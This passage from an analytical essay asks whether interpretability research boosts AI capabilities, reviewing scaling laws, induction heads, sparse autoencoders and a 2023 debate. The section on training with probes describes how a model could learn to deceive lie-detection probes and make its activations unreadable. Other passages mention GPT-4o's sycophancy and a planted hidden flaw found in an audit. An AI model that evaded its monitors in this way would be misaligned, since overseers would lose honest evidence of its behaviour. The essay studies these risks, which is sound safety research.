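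This is also a clear case of an interpretability tool being used for something it wasn't built for. The autoencoder came from the OpenAI project by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues. Meta's team used it for general pretraining, and safety was at most a possible later application. Interpretability probably made only a small counterfactual difference, though, because developers were already enriching the training target in other ways. DeepSeek, for example, had trained a model to predict several tokens at once.

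*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traces induction heads and other interpretable heads in the Pythia models back to the training data that produces them. Adding or removing a small share of the most influential examples changed how the heads emerged, while adding or removing random examples had no effect. Repetitive, structured text such as LaTeX and XML was especially influential, and in-context learning changed along with the induction heads.

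Developers could therefore add such text to make induction heads form sooner. This would probably shorten training only slightly, because in Anthropic's experiments they had formed by about 5 billion tokens, and developers now train on trillions. A similar method for abilities that emerge late in training would be much more useful.

### Whether training spoils the test

Many people concerned about safety object to using interpretability during training. They want to keep it as an independent check on a finished model, for example to detect lies. Such a check is trustworthy partly because training never rewarded the model for passing it. Once the reward depends on a probe, the model can earn it by becoming more honest or by learning to make false statements that the probe doesn't detect. In the second case, the probe's scores improve although the model is no more honest, and other tools that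 rely on the same activations may stop working too.

Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the method fail like this, but says that success depends on the details of the method. In the hallucination experiment, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on those of the frozen copy, which suggests that the model hadn't learned to hide its mistakes. Goodfire adds that the approach has kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. This is encouraging, but it concerns one behaviour in one fairly small model, and the evidence comes from Goodfire itself. Prasad and colleagues concede that more training could change the result.

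The company also suggests using different tools for training and testing. Training tools must take little compute because they run at every step, while the final test happens only once and can use slower, more thorough tools. But many interpretability tools rely on the same assumptions about how a model represents concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might evade the others. Goodfire acknowledges this limit and describes its solutions as hypothetical. Two Goodfire leaders agree that the techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet, according to the introduction to their Cognitive Revolution interview, *Don't Fight Backprop*.

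Nanda defends the research without endorsing its use in frontier models. He argues that developers already train on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and that only experiments can show whether internal measures are worse. He is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe as the model changes, since these could teach the model to make its activations hard to read. He also doubts that interpretability yet provides much of a test for training to spoil, because he knows of no lie detector he would trust.

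One of his critics replied that internals matter precisely because they are an auditor's last source of evidence. If training makes a model's behaviour unreliable as evidence, the auditor can turn to its written reasoning, and after that to its activations. The same critic expects laboratories to adopt any sufficiently useful technique unless someone has already shown that it leads models to hide things. This seems a realistic view of the incentives, and a good reason to run the experiments early.

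The two sides also disagree about how hard the methods would be to adopt, which matters for both spillover and safety. Nanda thinks that building the use of model internals into a leading laboratory's training software would be so much trouble that only a large gain would justify it. Another commenter estimated that the work would take a few days at most and thought it would pose little risk to the rest of the system. Both were mainly discussing probe-based rewards, which need no gradients through the probe. Methods that alter activations or gradients during training would require deeper changes.

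## Is the difference built in, or a matter of maturity?

This table compares the six cases on what researchers measured, which training setting the finding changed, and what it cost and gained. Gains are compute-equivalent unless otherwise stated.

| Case | Measured | Setting changed | Cost | Gain, and what would have come anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting compute | Loss | Model size, number of tokens | Hundreds of small runs to derive, a pocket calculator to apply | 1.6 to about 5.5; the correction came from outside safety research |
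| Hyperparameter transfer | Size of activations, or loss | Learning rate, initial weights | A search on small models, then simple formulas | Probably under 2; not safety research |
| Induction heads | Which heads continue repeated patterns | Architecture, by way of a recall test | Little for the test, much more for a design that passes it | About 1.2, perhaps a year sooner |
| Attention sinks | Where attention goes | Architecture (gates, an extra softmax term) | Under 2% more running time for the gate | 1.1 to 1.2, mostly from work on gating; not safety research |
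| Sparse autoencoders | Reconstruction error | None, apart from repairs to one small data set | Over a fifth of GPT-3's training compute for one collection, and new training for each new model | None measured |
| Use during training | Traits, errors and concepts in the activations | Data, rewards, updates | Probes or autoencoders, usually for one model | Rewards about 90 times cheaper in one experiment; no clear gain in training compute |

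The theory behind hyperparameter transfer is about activations, so the rows don't divide neatly into scaling research and the study of internals. Still, the last four cases have saved much less training compute than the first, and only the saving from induction heads began with safety research.

Most arguments about why this is so come from a 2023 debate. Partly because the H3 paper had alarmed some people in AI safety, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) asked in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* whether such findings might help capabilities more than safety. They also included signed opinions from several other researchers.

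### Arguments that the difference is built in

A participant in the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued, roughly, that lowering the loss is hard even for people who are trying, so people who are not trying will rarely do it by accident. The participant expected the same of people who prove theorems about neural networks. An opponent replied that the physicists who worked on nuclear fission had not been working on weapons.

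The induction-head case fits both positions. Anthropic's team wasn't trying to lower a model's loss when it described the circuit, but the H3 team was, and it used that description. So an interpretability finding can contribute to capabilities if someone else has that aim and carries out a second research project. Low yield is also common among deliberate attempts to improve models. When Gundlach and colleagues tested common improvements to the transformer one at a time, most made little difference, so interpretability's low yield is less distinctive than it looks.

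A related argument is that findings about one trained model don't carry over to the next. A scaling law is valuable because it holds for models nobody has trained yet. If a researcher finds that a model is biased in some domain, the likely remedy is to retrain it on more varied data from that domain, which doesn't help other models. The problem may also extend across architectures, since Barez and colleagues list transferability beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

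The best reply to this argument is that a tool can be general even when its findings are not. A software debugger speeds up work on every program, even though each program has different mistakes. Hobbhahn and Chan expect something similar from interpretability. A developer who could reliably tell whether a network had learned a concept would need fewer rounds of fine-tuning to teach it. The argument therefore depends on how many resources each new finding takes. Sparse autoencoders still require a lot, but better methods could require less, so the argument supports the structural view less than it seems to.

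Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued in his signed opinion that techniques that make a network easier to interpret, such as dividing it into modules or forcing its information through a bottleneck, tend to make it worse at its task. He allowed for exceptions, including some architectures and tools for editing models. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable, though one attempt had barely reduced performance. The weight-sparse transformers that OpenAI trained two years later fit Casper's pattern very well.

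But his point only covers changing a model to make it readable. Most interpretability researchers study a model as it is, which doesn't reduce its performance. Potts also disputes the stronger claim that quality and interpretability inherently conflict. He thinks neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on, because the networks are designed by people, closed, and deterministic. This is a fair reason to hope for good explanations, but not to expect that explaining a model will make it perform better.

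The last structural argument relies on the Bitter Lesson, Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods that benefit from more compute eventually beat systems built around human knowledge. In the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 post about H3, Chan thought the lesson applied to almost all attempts to add structure to neural networks. The exceptions raised in the thread were attention, skip connections (which carry activations past a layer unchanged), better ways of encoding a token's position, and layer normalisation.

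Potts replies that a proposal based on interpretability doesn't have to be hand-built in Sutton's sense. His example is position encoding. Early transformers gave every position in the text its own absolute code. Researchers identified the limits of these codes by studying the transformer and its learned representations, then found schemes that helped make very long contexts possible. Scaling up the old codes would not have been enough, and the new schemes contain no human knowledge about language.

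The list of exceptions supports Potts's view. Each one makes training easier or lets information move more freely through the network, as do the gates and hybrid layers that have lasted in recent models. H3's designers wanted a layer that could recall, and let training determine what it would recall. The lasting designs in these cases did not come from writing discovered circuits into a network by hand, a method to which the Bitter Lesson would be a serious objection.

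### Arguments that the methods are still weak

Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways in which interpretability could raise capabilities. It could directly produce an insight that improves networks, motivate someone else's capabilities work, or provide tools that speed that work up. In 2023 they knew of no examples of the first and only two clear examples of the second, H3 and Hyena. They noted that most advances had come from high-level insights combined with trial and error.

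They did not find this reassuring. They thought interpretability's usefulness for capabilities was probably "proportional to its usefulness for alignment", because better tools yield better insights for both. (Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) If so, the lack of spillover might only mean interpretability was too far behind the state of the art to be useful for anything.

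This is hard to reconcile with their own advice to circulate work with high capabilities potential privately and publish the rest widely. They also consider probing less risky than fundamental insights into networks. The advice only makes sense if the ratio of safety benefit to capability benefit differs from project to project. A perfect lie detector, for example, would be extremely valuable for safety, but it is not obvious how it would help a developer choose an architecture. Safety and capability benefits may be roughly proportional across the field as a whole but far from proportional for particular tools.

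Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, defended a stronger version. He thinks that aligning a network requires far more understanding than the field has, perhaps enough to write a C program by hand that performs about as well as GPT-2. People with that much insight would probably also find large improvements, since developers arrived at current architectures mostly by guesswork and are unlikely to be near the limit of what their hardware and data allow. He compares this to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for bombs and reactors. He also expects that directing a strong system is harder than building one, so anyone who learns to direct one will learn most of how to build one along the way.

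One weakness in this argument is that explaining a network doesn't necessarily show how to improve on it. A hand-written copy of GPT-2 might take far less compute to run, but it would only be as good as GPT-2, and its author would need a further idea to make it better. The modular-addition circuit is about as well understood as any, yet Nanda wrote that he would be surprised if his work on it were directly useful for capabilities. Bushnaq could fairly answer that it was a toy network solving a problem that people could already solve. His standard is so high that the prediction may go untested for a long time.

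In his own signed opinion, Nanda observed that interpretability had so far had little effect on either capabilities or alignment, mostly because researchers were not very good at it. If the ambitious claims came true, he expected it to be valuable for both, in a fairly correlated way. He added that people should plan for success, because if the field remained this bad at interpretability they should "just give up and do something else". His team partly did so in 2025, when it took a more pragmatic approach. With that change he revised his view of how far the pursuit of full understanding is likely to get, which is a separate question from whether interpretability's value for capabilities and its value for alignment would rise together.

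Later evidence supports him on the weakness. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story in safety. His test case was OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced it by informal analysis, and fixed it by improving later training and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). As far as the public knows, they did not use circuits or features.

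In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei also saw a gap between theory and practical value, although his company, Anthropic, had by then found over 30 million features in one of its commercial models. He suspected that even a small model contains at least a billion concepts. The essay does report some practical success, in an exercise where one team deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

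In 2026, Anthropic reported negative results for the kind of tools it often uses to assess its models before release. An AI agent had to use the tools' outputs to answer questions about what caused a model's behaviour. The causal relationship was almost never explicit in the outputs, so the agent had to infer it from correlations, often scattered over thousands of tokens. Anthropic warns that this test was only a proxy, because anyone who could run the model could have found the right answers by experiment, whereas its real assessments usually have no known answer to check against.

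Interpretability has been weak for safety too, as we would expect if the maturity view were right. But this does little to settle the matter, because we can't observe whether a method's usefulness for safety and for capabilities grows together while it is of little use for either.

In the 2023 debate, one participant commenting on the H3 post argued that most advances in interpretability would serve capabilities, because many more people work on capabilities than on alignment and capabilities are easier to improve. Another replied that this doesn't follow, because one more way to make a model more capable may add nothing if many already exist, whereas a first workable way to align it could matter enormously. The cases support this reply, since designers had a recall test before anyone described induction heads and had gates before they understood attention sinks.

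### Closing the research if it succeeds

If the maturity view is right, the field's past record is a poor guide to how it should handle future findings. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, drew this conclusion in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He supports interpretability research, and in 2023 he thought that the field was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But if the field ever succeeded well enough to matter for safety, he expected it to come across serious capability improvements first, and to need privacy before then.

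He prefers a network across organisations whose members share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. In his signed opinion for Hobbhahn and Chan's post, he says the promise should hold until humanity understands intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely. He considers it much more important to stop open publication of research aimed directly at capabilities.

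The most persuasive objection to Soares's proposal is that interpretability may improve through wide use. His proposal makes most sense if the field advances through a few large insights, which a small group could keep to itself. A commenter on his post thought interpretability was more like the car or the open-source software for training networks, which became good because thousands of people used them, complained and made small changes. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, five years on, every developer could easily look inside a model. Nanda also strongly opposed secrecy. He thought researchers should consider whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities, but that trying to track indirect effects would only paralyse them.

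Dangerous findings may also be hard to recognise in time. Bushnaq, who wants researchers to start setting up confidentiality agreements before they need them, doubts that anyone can tell in advance which insights will favour capabilities. He thinks the field would often know only years after publication. The induction-head paper is an example. One participant in the discussion admired Anthropic's work on transformer circuits but thought publishing it was harmful because it had inspired Hyena. Another valued it for drawing researchers into interpretability. With hindsight, the capability gain was small, so publishing seems to have been the right decision. A larger gain could have reversed that judgement, and nobody had measured the effect when Anthropic had to decide.

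### What the dates say about maturity

Interpretability isn't literally the younger field. Potts points out that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for tracing what an image classifier responds to and used it to find a state-of-the-art classifier. The Baidu team published its scaling curves four years later. Amodei dates the early era of mechanistic interpretability, which concentrated on image models, to between 2014 and 2020, and his own company's work on language models to 2021. By that dating, even the interpretability of language models is only about a year younger than the 2020 scaling law.

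Interpretability also influenced developers quickly. Anthropic published its paper on induction heads in March 2022, and the H3 paper presented a new architecture nine months later, in December. In scaling research, more than four years passed between Baidu's curves, in December 2017, and DeepMind's corrected rule for splitting compute, in March 2022. This comparison favors interpretability a little, because H3's designers were already looking for a better state-space model and OpenAI applied its own scaling law within months.

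The size of the effect needs explaining. If gains multiplied, a developer would need two or three 1.2-fold improvements to match the low estimate of the gain from the corrected compute split (1.6-fold), and more than nine to match the high estimate (5.5-fold). In practice it would take more, because gains usually overlap.

A gain of 1.2 is normal for a change to an architecture, and most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested brought less. The corrected compute split is the unusual result. Its gain was large because the split between model size and data determines how a developer spends the entire training budget, and the field's earlier advice on it was wrong. Part of the difference between the two fields therefore comes from a mistake in scaling research, not from anything about interpretability. The transformer brought a gain far above 1.2, but it is one exception among many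 attempts at new architectures.

This leaves a narrower version of the maturity view, that interpretability's methods are weak for reasons other than age, which could still be true. The early scaling researchers already had a reliable method, since their curves fitted well, but they hadn't asked the right question about how to divide the budget. Interpretability researchers have plenty of questions but lack a method that reliably answers them correctly for large models.

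### One precedent, chosen because it spilled over

Even if the two fields were identical, the original inference would suffer from selection bias. People cite scaling laws as a warning because scaling laws spilled over, but nobody cites the many other lines of safety research that had no visible effect on capabilities. Casper mentions a second precedent, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, but people remember it for the same reason. An unbiased estimate would require listing everything safety researchers were working on in, for instance, 2017, and counting how many of those lines of work later made models stronger or cheaper.

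However, the small gains so far don't show that interpretability is safe to publish. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that research impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few findings have most of the effect. Someone who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about what a major one would do. Their example is a breakthrough on superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. Such a breakthrough could make models far easier to interpret, but it might also suggest an architecture that needs a tenth of the compute.

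A small calculation shows how little four cases can tell. Suppose that one interpretability finding in fifty leads to a large gain in capabilities. The chance of seeing no large gain among four findings is then 0.98⁴, or 92%. If the rate were as high as one in five, the chance would still be 0.8⁴, or 41%. So the record counts against the idea that large spillover is typical of interpretability, but it can't distinguish a rare event from one that never happens. (The four cases were not a random sample either. They include the best-known claims of spillover, which makes the lack of a large one slightly more informative.)

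Chan took a similar position on H3 at the time. He thought a single case was too little evidence for the paper to change anyone's view much in either direction.

### Influence that leaves no citation

The four questions can only detect spillover that somebody recorded. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024), by the pseudonymous writer plex, suggests that companies might have a general interest in interpretability that no single paper would reveal. The United States spent 4.4% of its federal budget on the space race at its peak, and plex connects this spending to the similarity between the technology needed to land a rocket on a chosen part of the moon and that needed to land one on a Soviet city. Similarly, understanding a model's internals would let companies find its inefficiencies, whatever the researchers intended.

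In the discussion that followed, one commenter said that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major counterfactual contribution to capabilities. Another was willing to bet against this, arguing that Chris Olah's articles had shaped how many people think about neural networks and had probably improved their decisions in ways that no one could trace. The commenter compared the articles to *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a popular mathematics textbook. It is hard to believe that the book had no effect on machine learning, even though it would be difficult to name an advance that came from it.

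The first commenter doubted that the most important intuitions had come from interpretability. They also thought this kind of influence was a poor explanation for company funding, since organisations that respond to incentives usually neglect such diffuse benefits. The commenter seems right about funding, but the claim about intuitions is harder to judge because both sides relied on their impressions of colleagues.

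An earlier exchange, from 2023, suggests a way to find out. Two participants discussed a bet on whether good machine-learning engineers, if surveyed, would put any of Olah's interpretability work among the ten things most worth reading to get better at their job. One thought it about four times as likely that none of his work would appear as that some would. The other would have bet that some would appear, but only at favourable odds. Such a survey would measure what engineers value, which is different from what made their models better.

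Interpretability can influence capabilities research through people as well as papers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where much of this debate took place, thinks interpretability attracts young safety researchers partly because it trains them for well-paid jobs in ordinary machine learning. Some of them will take those jobs. This is probably real spillover, but it comes from the engineering skills the research requires rather than from any finding, and other technical safety research that involves training models would have the same effect. In a later review of the post, plex acknowledged this reasoning and stood by the main claim that interpretability has strong potential to boost capabilities.

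### A dividing line inside each field

Interpretability may be too broad a category for this question. Casper doubted that it was the best one, because different kinds of interpretability research have very different implications and basic research of any kind can have unexpected uses. Hobbhahn and Chan rank the risk of projects by how fundamental they are. In their view, insights into how networks work in general carry the most risk, since they can change architectures or training methods. Techniques for detecting something, such as probes, carry less, and finding another circuit carries very little. In a footnote on superposition, they consider a sparse coding scheme (the approach behind sparse autoencoders) less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into transformers.

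A participant in the H3 discussion instead distinguished exploratory research from targeted research. Anthropic had tried to understand transformers in general and had inspired new architectures, while a smaller project that looked only for a model's values had produced a way of steering it. This participant therefore wanted researchers to study subjects whose only likely use is alignment. Someone else objected that a large part of the reason for exploring is to solve problems nobody has thought of yet, which targeted research can't do.

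The table divides more clearly between general findings and findings about one model than between the two fields. Rules for splitting compute and setting learning rates are general, and so are induction heads and attention sinks, which appear in transformers from many developers. All of these changed what developers build. The labels of an autoencoder's features describe a single model and have changed very little. Scaling research also produces findings about single models. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss was useful to OpenAI but of no direct use for training any other model.

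But generality isn't enough. Superposition seems to occur in every kind of network, and knowing about it has not yet helped developers build a better one. The line between general and model-specific findings is also imperfect, because Meta's CoCoMix used features from GPT-2 to train a different model. The findings that made a difference could also be expressed in terms of something a developer chooses. This was true of the theory of activation sizes from the start, but it became true of induction heads only when the H3 team turned the circuit into a test for new layers.

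This combination explains the six cases better than either original view, but it was drawn from those cases, so a good fit is expected. It needs testing on findings that nobody has applied yet.

### What each view predicts

The views make different predictions only if interpretability gets much better. In that event:

| | Structural view | Maturity view | Dividing line inside each field |
|---|---|---|---|
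| Audits and lie detection | Improve | Improve | Improve |
| Gains from studying one model | Stay near 1 | Rise along with the safety tools | Limited to repairs of that model |
| Gains from general findings about networks | Stay small | Rise along with the safety tools | Rare, but sometimes large |

Anthropic's goals for interpretability give a rough date for testing the maturity view. Amodei wrote that the company aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and that he would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. If Anthropic meets these goals and its models gain only a reduction in faults, then interpretability's usefulness for capabilities is not proportional to its usefulness for safety. If researchers begin to find better architectures or training data with the same tools, the structural view is wrong. If the tools remain weak,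 neither view will have been tested.

A controlled experiment could give an answer sooner. Two teams would get the same compute and time to improve a small model. One would have the best interpretability tools, and the other would have only behavioural tests and trial and error. Only improvements that also worked in a larger model would count, because many architectural gains disappear with scale. If the maturity view is right, the interpretability team's advantage should grow each time somebody repeats the experiment with better tools. If the structural view is right, that team would have no advantage, or would even do worse, because explaining the model would leave it less time to try things out.

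Two possible developments would do little to settle this question. Companies may start to pay for interpretability without their models becoming more capable. Amodei says that Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from it, especially in industries that highly value explanations. The law requires explanations in mortgage lending. Companies may also stop publishing their interpretability research, which could mean either that they had found something that improves models or that they were withholding research for safety, as Soares asks them to do.

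Spillover could increase even if the methods don't improve. Trial and error at full size becomes more expensive as models grow, and one commenter on Soares's post expected developers to turn to interpretability for ideas as a result. Small-scale experiments guided by scaling laws partly reduce their need to do so.

Researchers' aims are also changing. In 2023 Nanda wanted a field that prized understanding and did not reward people for making models better. In 2025 Potts advised the field to improve models in more concrete ways and to "diversify away from AI safety". Goodfire wants to use interpretability to build "intentionally designed systems". People who aim to improve models will presumably do so more often, so a rise in spillover after 2025 would not by itself support the maturity view. Gains that start from teams still working only on safety will be more informative.
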